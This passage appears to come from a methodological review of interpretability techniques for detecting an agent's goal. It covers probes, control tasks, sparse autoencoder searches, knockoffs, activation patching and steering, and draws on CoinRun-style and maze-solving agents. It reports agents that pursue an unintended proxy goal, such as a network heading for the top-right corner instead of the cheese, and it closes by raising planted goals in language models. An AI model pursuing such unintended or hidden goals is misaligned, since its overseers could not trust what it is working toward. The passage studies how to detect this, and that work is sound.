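*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe therefore does best on the control task by memorising each word's tag and guessing the most common tag for new words, which is nothing like learning grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticises the method, reporting that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used a random model instead of a trained one. This suggests that control accuracy depends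 partly on the network's representations, not just on the power of the probe.

A more serious limitation for finding a goal is that random labels can't show whether a probe reads the coin or the exit, because they have no connection with either. If probes score 50% on random labels, the exit probe's selectivity for coins is 48 percentage points, only 2 less than a perfect coin probe's.

A better control preserves the relationship between the labels and the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's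 success rate but made the individual labels random. They measured performance by the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes evidently detect something besides position.

For the coin agent, the equivalent would be to shuffle the coin labels among scenes with an exit, and separately among scenes without one. The exit would still predict the shuffled labels 98% of the time, so the exit probe's selectivity would fall to zero.

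Researchers can also hold out whole environments. Scenes left out at random come from the same kinds of level as the training scenes, so the coin still appears with the exit. If researchers instead test the probe in levels where the coin has been moved away from the exit, a probe that tracks the exit will fail. Success in these levels is less conclusive, because it rules out only the correlates that the new levels separate from the coin.

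A third option is to balance the test set, with 250 scenes for each of the four combinations of coin and exit. The controls give these results for the 1,000 scenes above:

| Test for detecting coins | Probe reads the exit | Probe reads "coin or exit" | Probe reads the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test set | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Selectivity against random labels | 48 points | 49 points | 50 points |
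| Selectivity against labels shuffled within exit and no-exit scenes | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Accuracy on the 20 separating cases | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Balancing the test set shows what an existing probe detects. If the researcher also balances the training set, the exit no longer helps predict the label, and the new probe will use any direction that carries information about coins. This is a good way to find a coin feature, but it doesn't show that the network uses that feature. Both methods require the researcher to have already thought of the exit as a possible correlate.

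Another approach is to train a biased probe and then try to remove the bias. A benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal trains probes on data in which, for example, every doctor is male. It then deletes the sparse autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. A good autoencoder should score well because it separates gender from profession. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that at the benchmark's standard setting, two of four autoencoders scored worse as they were trained for longer. The paper also tested autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true features were known. When the benchmark deleted many features, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower. The paper recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark to evaluate autoencoders.

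### The best match among 65,536 features

Sparse autoencoders make it easy to search for a feature without training a probe on all the activations. The researcher labels some contexts, computes each feature's correlation with the label, and examines the best match. But the best of many correlations can be high by chance, even if no feature is related to the label.

Suppose a researcher compares 65,536 independent features with a label over 200 contexts. If a feature is unrelated to the label, its correlation with it will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√200 = 0.07. A single unrelated feature will therefore exceed 0.14 in either direction only about 5% of the time. But 5% of 65,536 is nearly 3,300 features. For M features and n contexts, a standard bound on the expected size of the largest correlation is

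√(2 ln(2M) / n) = √(2 × ln(131,072) / 200) ≈ 0.34.

The expected value is slightly below this bound, at about 0.31. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore not unusual for a feature found by searching, although it would be impressive for one chosen in advance. Halving the number of features barely lowers the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Using four times as many contexts halves the bound to 0.17. A researcher can also choose a feature on one set of contexts and test only that feature on another.

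If the features are not independent, the researcher can estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels among the contexts, computing all 65,536 correlations again, and recording the largest. After several hundred repetitions, they know how large the best match tends to be when there is no real relationship. Each repetition needs to include every feature, because the winning feature was selected for having the largest correlation, and shuffling the labels for that feature alone would underestimate the chance level.

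*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this method to the evidence that models' representations converge as the models improve. Researchers often test for convergence by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest similarity. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score rises by chance, and the bound on this increase also grows with the square root of a logarithm. On some popular measures, wider models also score higher by chance, because the similarity of two unrelated representations grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs.

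Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. They shuffled the pairing of images and text, took the similarity that chance alone would rarely exceed as a threshold τ, and rescaled each score s as

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0),

where s_max is the highest possible similarity. For one standard measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. A measure of whether two models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. So part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models, but agreement about neighbours survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction, with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

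When we search a new model for a goal feature that resembles a known one, a larger model will contain a closer match by chance because it has more candidate features. Shuffling can correct for this, but it has the same weakness as random control labels. It breaks F's link to the exit as well as its link to the coin, so an exit detector will easily pass as a coin feature.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

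Researchers often want a list of relevant features, not just the best one. They may accept some mistakes on the list if they can limit the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of listed features that are irrelevant. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that the researcher constructs without looking at the labels. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original does.

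He trains one classifier on the originals and the copies together, then computes

W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If feature j is irrelevant, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate below q, the method selects all features with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest threshold t for which

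(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar applied this to a sparse autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He started with the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have had values of −0.158 or lower, because the ratio had to stay below 0.1.

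Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the other three quarters don't. The claim about the other three quarters is too strong, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It can miss a feature because the effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The limit on false discoveries also depends on a model of how the features vary. He used a Gaussian model, which is a doubtful fit for features that are zero most of the time. He also kept only the most active features, which may have excluded some that matter in rare situations. This step could remove a feature for a goal that a model pursues only occasionally.

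Knockoffs are more useful than shuffling when the candidates include both a coin feature and an exit feature. If the data contain enough cases that separate the coin from the exit, the exit feature adds nothing once the classifier has the coin feature, so it should do no better than its knockoff. But if the two features always vary together, Enkhbayar's construction makes each knockoff almost identical to its original. No feature can then beat its knockoff by much, so the method is unlikely to select any, which is reasonable when the data cannot separate the coin from the exit. If the candidates include only an exit feature, the method may select it because it does predict coins.

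### Are sparse autoencoder features better candidates?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly hoping to find the features a network actually uses. If an autoencoder's dictionary contained those features, a match between one of them and the coin would be stronger evidence than a match with an arbitrary direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested in two ways whether dictionaries do contain them.

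The first test used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would usually count as a good result. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features, which is again a problem for anyone looking for a rare goal.

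Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. In one partly random version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point. It scored nearly the same as fully trained autoencoders at producing features that people can interpret (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72).

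These directions were not entirely random, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so training could change up to 36% of its squared length. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the autoencoders were clearly worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74. But they could be just as good at predicting a concept from one feature. In one comparison, both versions scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a case against using them.

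Even a feature that responds to only one concept may not be a complete or separate representation of it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined several concepts at once, including sentiment, subject area, voice and tense. Each feature was usually sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Amplifying one feature often changed several concepts. If the coin agent is similar, F could respond only to exits and still be a small part of how the network represents them, and changing F might affect much else.

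The best-matching feature may also have little effect on what the network does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first will predict the output perfectly and imply that raising the first by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising only the first doesn't change the output. The two activations never differ in the network's ordinary activity, so no score based on that activity can show which one affects the output. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result that covers correlations, rankings and probe weights.

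Someone with access to the network can do better by computing gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output. The predicted effect of an edit Δ is then

α = average of (Δ · gradient of the output),

taken over the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared this with the predictions of probes in four language models. When they switched off single features and the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for the probe.

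The probe did worse than chance partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. It read only the last position in the text, where some of the features never fired, and they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Reading an average over all positions mostly fixed the first problem, but the probes still overstated the effects. The gradient also became unreliable for most features when the researchers made very large changes.

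In one example, which the researchers chose after seeing the main results, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked directly inside GPT-OSS-20B for information about a goal. As discussed earlier, the model's wrong turns and attraction to a useless key make it harder to infer goals from its behaviour. The model saw a whole grid as text, with one token for each square, and chose one move at a time towards a marked goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from open rooms to mazes. For each combination of size and density, they made 10 grids and ran the model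 10 times on each grid.

They first checked whether the model's success depended on irrelevant details. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model had not simply learned to head for, say, the bottom right corner.

Arghal and colleagues also used keys as decoys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Keys attract the model even though nobody asked it to collect them, so they are a useful test for any feature that supposedly marks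 the goal.

Probes were trained to read the model's internal map of the grid from activations recorded at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe had to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside a small grid. A non-linear probe was correct about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe.

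Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe could also explain it. The probe adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so moving from one square to another changes its odds of "goal" against "open" by the same factor in every grid, wherever the goal is. This probe could not read out a changing goal position even if the model encoded it linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each square, or multiplying the activations by the coordinates, would be a fairer test.

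The 70% accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the probe can find the goal, because it covers every type of square. An 11-by-11 grid has 121 squares and only one goal, so a probe could label more than 99% of the squares correctly and never find it. The results for goal squares alone are more informative. The non-linear probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often gave nearby squares the same label. A probe that marked a nine-square block containing each goal would find every goal, but only 11% of the squares it marked would be correct. The square with the highest predicted probability of being the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest grids.

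On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that some apparent mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is plausible, but the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a wrong map would make many moves look sensible. A researcher could estimate the chance level by adding the same kinds of error to each map at random. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87% across the five sizes, so the decoded map is at best an imprecise version of what the model used.

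Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move. However, larger probes were not consistently better, which is evidence that the probes were not solving the grids themselves.

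### A goal, or a belief about the grid?

The model has to represent where the marked square is in order to reach it, but it could represent the square without trying to reach it. In the ordinary grids, the marked square is also the square the model is trying to reach, just as the coin and the exit are in the same place. A probe that finds this square may therefore be reading the model's belief about the grid rather than its goal.

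The change during reasoning fits this interpretation. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, and the goal square became harder to find, while the next move became easier to predict. If the probe were reading the state that keeps the model pursuing the goal, the signal would be unlikely to fade just before the model acts. But the evidence is not decisive, because the model may have started to encode its goal in a form the probe could not read.

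A better test would be to train a second probe to find the key, then compare runs in which the model pursued the key with runs in which it didn't. If the probe finds the key equally well in both, it is probably just detecting where the key is on the map. If a "goal" signal moves to the key only when the model is about to collect it, the signal tracks what the model pursues.

The researcher could also show the model one grid with two marked squares and vary only the instruction about which to reach. A feature that only represents the grid should then stay the same across runs, while a feature for the goal should change. However, a feature that changes might only represent which square the instruction mentioned. Adding runs where the prompt mentions a square only to tell the model to avoid it would help distinguish such a feature from one for the goal.

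None of these comparisons would show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Arghal and colleagues did a preliminary test of this by replacing activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. When they replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where their map probe had worked, the model's moves did not change.

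## Does changing the feature change what the agent pursues?

Arghal and colleagues patched one layer of their language model, and its moves stayed the same. The model may not have been using the information in that layer, or it may have had another copy elsewhere. To learn anything from an intervention, a researcher must first predict what should happen if the feature represents the goal and what should happen if it doesn't.

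### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of an input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding intends these as building blocks that different theories of content can adapt, not as a complete definition.

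Probes test the first condition. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about property Z that remains for someone who has seen the activations h. A low loss therefore guarantees a high value for

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

In the training levels, F easily meets this condition for both the coin and the exit.

Testing use requires an ablation. In Harding's version, the researcher edits the activations so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for any other property Y make almost the same predictions as before. For an edit a, this means

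H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) and D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where g_Z and g_Y are the probes' predictions and D_KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the system then performs worse, it was using the information about Z. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode that information, so the edit should have these effects on every probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. In practice, a researcher would train several probes for each property and check them all.

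This test doesn't work on the coin agent's training levels, because any probe that succeeds for the coin there also succeeds for the exit. An edit that makes these probes' predictions about the coin much less certain must change their predictions about the exit by the same amount. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated this way, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

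On levels where the coin and exit are apart, the two sets of probes can differ, and the researcher may be able to erase information about one object while keeping information about the other. Suppose the coin is halfway along the level. If the agent used to stop at the coin but runs past it once the coin information is erased, this favours COIN or COIN-OR-EXIT. If it used to run to the exit but can't find it without the exit information, this favours EXIT. If it runs right whatever the researcher erases, neither object was guiding it. The original CoinRun actor, which ran through the permeable wall, might well give this last result.

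Harding's test for misrepresentation is to edit the activations until the probes' predictions for Z are closer to the truth, again without disturbing other properties, and check whether the output improves. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activations so that the probes predict "waltzes" is a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

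This test is harder to apply to the coin agent, because whether an output has improved depends on the task. Suppose F is inactive at a coin halfway along and the agent runs past it. The researcher switches F on at the coin, and the agent stops there. If the task is to collect coins, the edit helped, because F should have been active at the coin, but if the task is to reach the exit, the edit did harm by activating F where there was no exit. So we can't use the test to identify the agent's goal, because we would need to know the goal to score the result. Harding's account avoids this problem because it concerns properties of inputs in tasks where the measure of success is already fixed. When the goal is unknown, it is better to record where the agent goes after each edit than to judge whether its performance improved.

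### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made edits of this kind to a close relative of the coin agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. In all 100,000 generated training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

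Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in the maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after they accounted for path length. Only path length should matter if the network's goal were to reach the cheese quickly, so they concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers its pursuit. They describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, which means that neither CHEESE nor CORNER alone would be a correct label for its goal.

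A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most probable move at the split 40% of the time when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

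The difference is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. A broader comparison, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing these channels changed the probabilities of moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. We would expect a smaller difference in this comparison, because at most squares the network doesn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner. Even so, much of these channels' effect doesn't seem to depend on where the cheese is.

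Mini and colleagues also redirected the network by hand. They set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and they had more trouble steering it to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

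They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is a per-move average, not a success rate. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.647, the network has about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of making no wrong turn, although it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

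The experiments fit a more modest description of these channels than the paper's term, "goal representations." The channels seem to mark where the cheese is, and the edits gave the network a false location for it. The network's tendency to approach cheese may have stayed the same. The results are still useful evidence about its goals, because a network that pursued only the corner would not be expected to follow the mark.

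Another of their experiments looks more like a change of goal. They recorded the activations with the agent at the start of a maze, once with cheese and once without, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations in 100 mazes, the network became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the split. It might seem that they had removed its desire for cheese. But at the starting square, subtracting the vector gives

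A(cheese) − [A(cheese) − A(no cheese)] = A(no cheese),

where A stands for all the activations in that layer. The later layers therefore receive exactly what they would have received if the maze had contained no cheese. The equation doesn't have to hold once the agent has moved, but Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector usually had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese, with a few exceptions. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A desire for cheese should apply wherever the cheese is, so the vector probably removes a belief that there is cheese in a particular place.

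Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which a path reached further into the top right. Adding the vector drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. They suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that the vector raises this priority. The vector could instead represent only that a path into the corner exists, because that was the difference between the two mazes.

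### Changing plans and changing rewards

Intermediate steps may be easier to find and edit than final goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game, and the paper tests whether it learned to plan anyway.

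For each square, the probes were trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels came from what the agent did later in the episode. Each probe read only the 32 activations at the matching location and had just 160 weights, yet these probes did far better than probes that read the board. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and in some cases the agent's planned route changed from a shorter one that would have failed to a longer one that worked.

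Bush and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the activations, and the agent formed and carried out a different plan. Their experiments therefore provide evidence both that the activations contain information about the plan and that the agent uses it. But the agent could change its plan without changing its goal, for example by pushing a box along another route while still aiming to get it onto a target. A researcher who took "push this box left" to be the agent's goal would predict its next moves correctly but might be wrong about what it would do if a wall blocked the way.

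The same approach failed on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The experimenter trained probes for four possible short-term goals: the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that saw only the agent's observations, because the situation usually makes the next sensible step obvious. Without this comparison, the experimenter could easily have mistaken the high accuracy for evidence that the agent represented its goals. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations didn't change what it pursued.

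Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, made the original do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The transplants changed what the agent pursued, but they may have strengthened immediate reactions, such as attacking any cow in view, without affecting any longer-term planning. We also learn little from this about what the original agent was pursuing, because the new goals came from new training.

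A simple thermostat shows why a goal might be in the weights. It turns on the heating when

T* − T > 0,

where T is the temperature of the room and T* is the target. A network could compute this with T* as a fixed weight, and then no activation would represent the target separately. Someone who recorded the activations would see the difference between the target and the room temperature, but would have to look at how the network computes that difference to find the target.

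### When a successful edit misleads

Suppose that a researcher wants to patch only one direction v, a vector of length 1, from run A into run B. If p_A and p_B measure how far the activations in each run extend along v, the patched activations are

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

The feature G keeps the coin agent pursuing its goal and is equally active in every scene, so p_A = p_B in this formula and the patch does nothing. Patching between two runs of the same agent therefore fails to detect a constant goal, just as correlation does. The researcher would have to ablate G or set it to a value it doesn't normally have.

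Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a less obvious problem. A patch along v can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use v. This can happen when v combines two perpendicular directions, which we can call u and w:

v = (u + w) / √2.

The activity along u differs between A and B, but no later layer responds to u. The later layers would respond to w, but its activity is the same in both runs. Suppose A is a scene with a coin and B is a scene without one. If u is 4 in A and 0 in B, and w is 0 in both, then p_A = 4/√2 and p_B = 0. The patch adds

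(4/√2) × (u + w)/√2 = 2u + 2w.

The later layers ignore the change along u but respond to the change along w, so the agent behaves as if there were a coin. The researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses v to register coins. Activity along u correlated with the coin and activity along w affected behaviour, but the network had no connection between the two until the patch created one.

One way to detect this is to patch the whole layer. In the example, that would set u to 4 and leave w at 0, so the agent's behaviour wouldn't change. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the researcher should be suspicious. However, the layer might instead contain two directions that really do carry the information and whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the usual explanation, because their results suggest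 that almost every layer of a certain type would have to contain such a pair.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a language model choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the model's answer when patched, and found one in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to this task. The layer was an MLP, which expands its activations into many dimensions and then compresses them. The compression discards many directions, so there are many candidates for u. In another part of the model, the same search found a direction that the model did seem to use, and they confirmed this with further experiments on how it fitted into the model's computation. They also argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer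 adds its output.

Researchers can also sometimes change what a model recalls about a landmark by editing a layer that does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of edit can work through the same sort of dormant pathway. We therefore can't conclude that a layer stores a fact or a goal just because editing the layer changes what the model recalls or pursues.

Even if the direction is right, the size of the edit may cause trouble. Harding warns that an intervention can move activations far from their usual values and make the later layers behave strangely, especially if there are many later layers. Mini and colleagues tuned the value for channel 55, +5.5, on one maze. It then worked in other mazes, but the network may still respond differently to an unusually strong signal than to ordinary cheese.

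Harding suggests looking for the smallest edit that has the intended effect, comparing it with random edits of the same size, and checking how it changes each layer's predictions as well as the final output. Copying activations from another run avoids values that never occur naturally, but the model might have made a mistake in that run. For example, if F fired at a coin against a tall wall, a researcher who patched that activity into another scene and labelled it "exit" would copy F's error too. Copying only some of the activations may also create a combination that occurs in neither run.

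An edit that doesn't change the agent's behavior can also mislead, because networks sometimes have backup components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher ablates the main one. If two features can each guide the coin agent to the exit, ablating only one may have no visible effect.

### A new goal, a false belief or a habit

Even if an intervention works, involves no dormant pathway and keeps all activations within their normal range, the researcher may not be able to tell whether it changed the agent's goal.

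The thermostat's behaviour depends only on T* − T, the target minus the reading, so raising the target by 3 degrees has the same effect on the heating as lowering the reading by 3 degrees. Someone who watches only the heating can't tell which of the two an edit changed. They would also need to observe something that depends on the reading alone, such as a display of the room temperature.

The same uncertainty affects steering. Suppose the coin agent normally runs past coins to the exit. A researcher adds a direction to its activations, and it now stops at a coin halfway along the level. The edit may have given the agent the goal COIN. It may instead have made the agent falsely believe that the exit is halfway along or that coins are exits, or just made it more likely to stand still.

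To distinguish these, the researcher can apply the same edit in a level where the coin is far behind the agent and the exit is close ahead:

| What the edit did | What the agent should do in the new level |
|---|---|
| Gave it the goal COIN | Turn back to the coin |
| Made it register an exit halfway along | Stop halfway along, where there is nothing |
| Made it mistake coins for exits | Run to the real exit, which is closer |
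| Made it more likely to stand still | Stop as soon as the edit takes effect |

An agent with the goal COIN-OR-EXIT would also run to the real exit, as in the third row. It would go to the same places in every level as an agent that wants exits and mistakes all coins for them. To separate these two explanations, the researcher would need something like the thermostat's display. For example, if another part of the network predicts when the level will end, it might show whether the agent expects the level to end at a coin. If nothing else in the network depends on whether an object is a coin or an exit, it isn't clear that the two explanations differ.

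The third kind of explanation, a change of habit, is easier to confuse with a change of goal in language models. If a steering vector makes a model talk about some objective more often, the model may have acquired that objective, or it may just be more likely to produce the relevant words. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities with tasks where the model has to pursue the objective without mentioning it.

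### How far the evidence generalises

Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims generalise only as far as the causal evidence behind them. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusals, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the activations causes more refusals, we can say that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested. We can't yet say we have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new kind of attack.

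Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers and found that roughly half could imply more than the evidence supported. Many of these claims used words such as "encodes", which some readers take as a causal claim and others as a loose description. They therefore call these cases potential gaps, and they treat the survey as a pilot study. "Goal representation" is similarly ambiguous. In the maze study, it could mean a state that tracks the cheese, a state that affects where the network goes, or a state that makes the cheese the network's goal. The experiments mainly support the first two.

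According to Joshi and colleagues, a working steering vector lets us control a behaviour. To show that the vector corresponds to a variable in the network's own computation, we would also want to know whether it works on new kinds of input, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and combines predictably with other edits. The cheese vector combines well with the corner vector, since subtracting the first while adding the second produced both effects at once. But it works poorly on new kinds of input, because it stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares from its original position.

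Some researchers, including Nanda and colleagues in 2025, favour a more pragmatic approach. They think interpretability researchers should choose practical tasks that are good proxies for what they ultimately want to achieve, and judge methods by whether they succeed at those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. The coin agent supports their reply, because an edit that makes it reach the coin more reliably in the training levels could have strengthened its pursuit of the coin, its pursuit of the exit or its habit of moving right. A developer can ignore the difference only if the agent never needs to work outside those levels.

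### An edit with a different prediction for each goal

A separating intervention edits a feature in a level where the coin and exit are apart, and where the expected result depends on which candidate goal the agent has. Like any intervention in Woodward's sense, it should change the feature without changing anything else that affects where the agent goes.

Suppose balanced tests have shown that F responds to exits and not to coins. This doesn't reveal the agent's goal, because an agent that wants coins might also keep track of exits. The researcher puts the agent in a level with the coin far behind it and the exit close ahead, lets it run normally, and then runs the same level with F switched off:

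| Candidate goal | Normal run | Run with F switched off |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | Turn back to the coin | Turn back to the coin |
| EXIT | Run to the exit | Lose its direction |
| COIN-OR-EXIT | Run to the exit | Turn back to the coin |
| None of these, only a habit of moving right | Run right | Run right |

In the normal run, every candidate except COIN predicts that the agent will run towards the exit. The other three make different predictions for when F is switched off. The researcher should write down these predictions before the experiment, since almost any result would be easy to explain afterwards. Repeating the test in levels where the exit is on the left would also help, because an agent that "loses its direction" might still drift to the right.

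The predictions assume that F is the agent's only source of information about the exit. If a backup feature takes over when F is switched off, agents with the goals EXIT and COIN-OR-EXIT will keep running to the exit, and both will seem to have a habit of moving right. The researcher can check for this by removing the exit from the picture the agent sees. If that changes the agent's course but switching off F doesn't, the information must also reach the agent's decisions by another route. Similarly, Mini and colleagues found that real cheese attracted their network more reliably than edits to the 11 channels did.

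For the coin agent, changing the picture is easier than editing F and tests the goal more directly. Switching off F adds evidence about which internal state guides the agent. That could be valuable for a system whose candidate goals would lead to different behavior only in situations too dangerous to stage. Researchers could compare the two kinds of test in safe situations and, if the results agree, use feature edits alone where they can't stage the situation. They would still be assuming that the feature plays the same role in the dangerous situation as in the safe ones.

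## Can planted goals be found inside language models?

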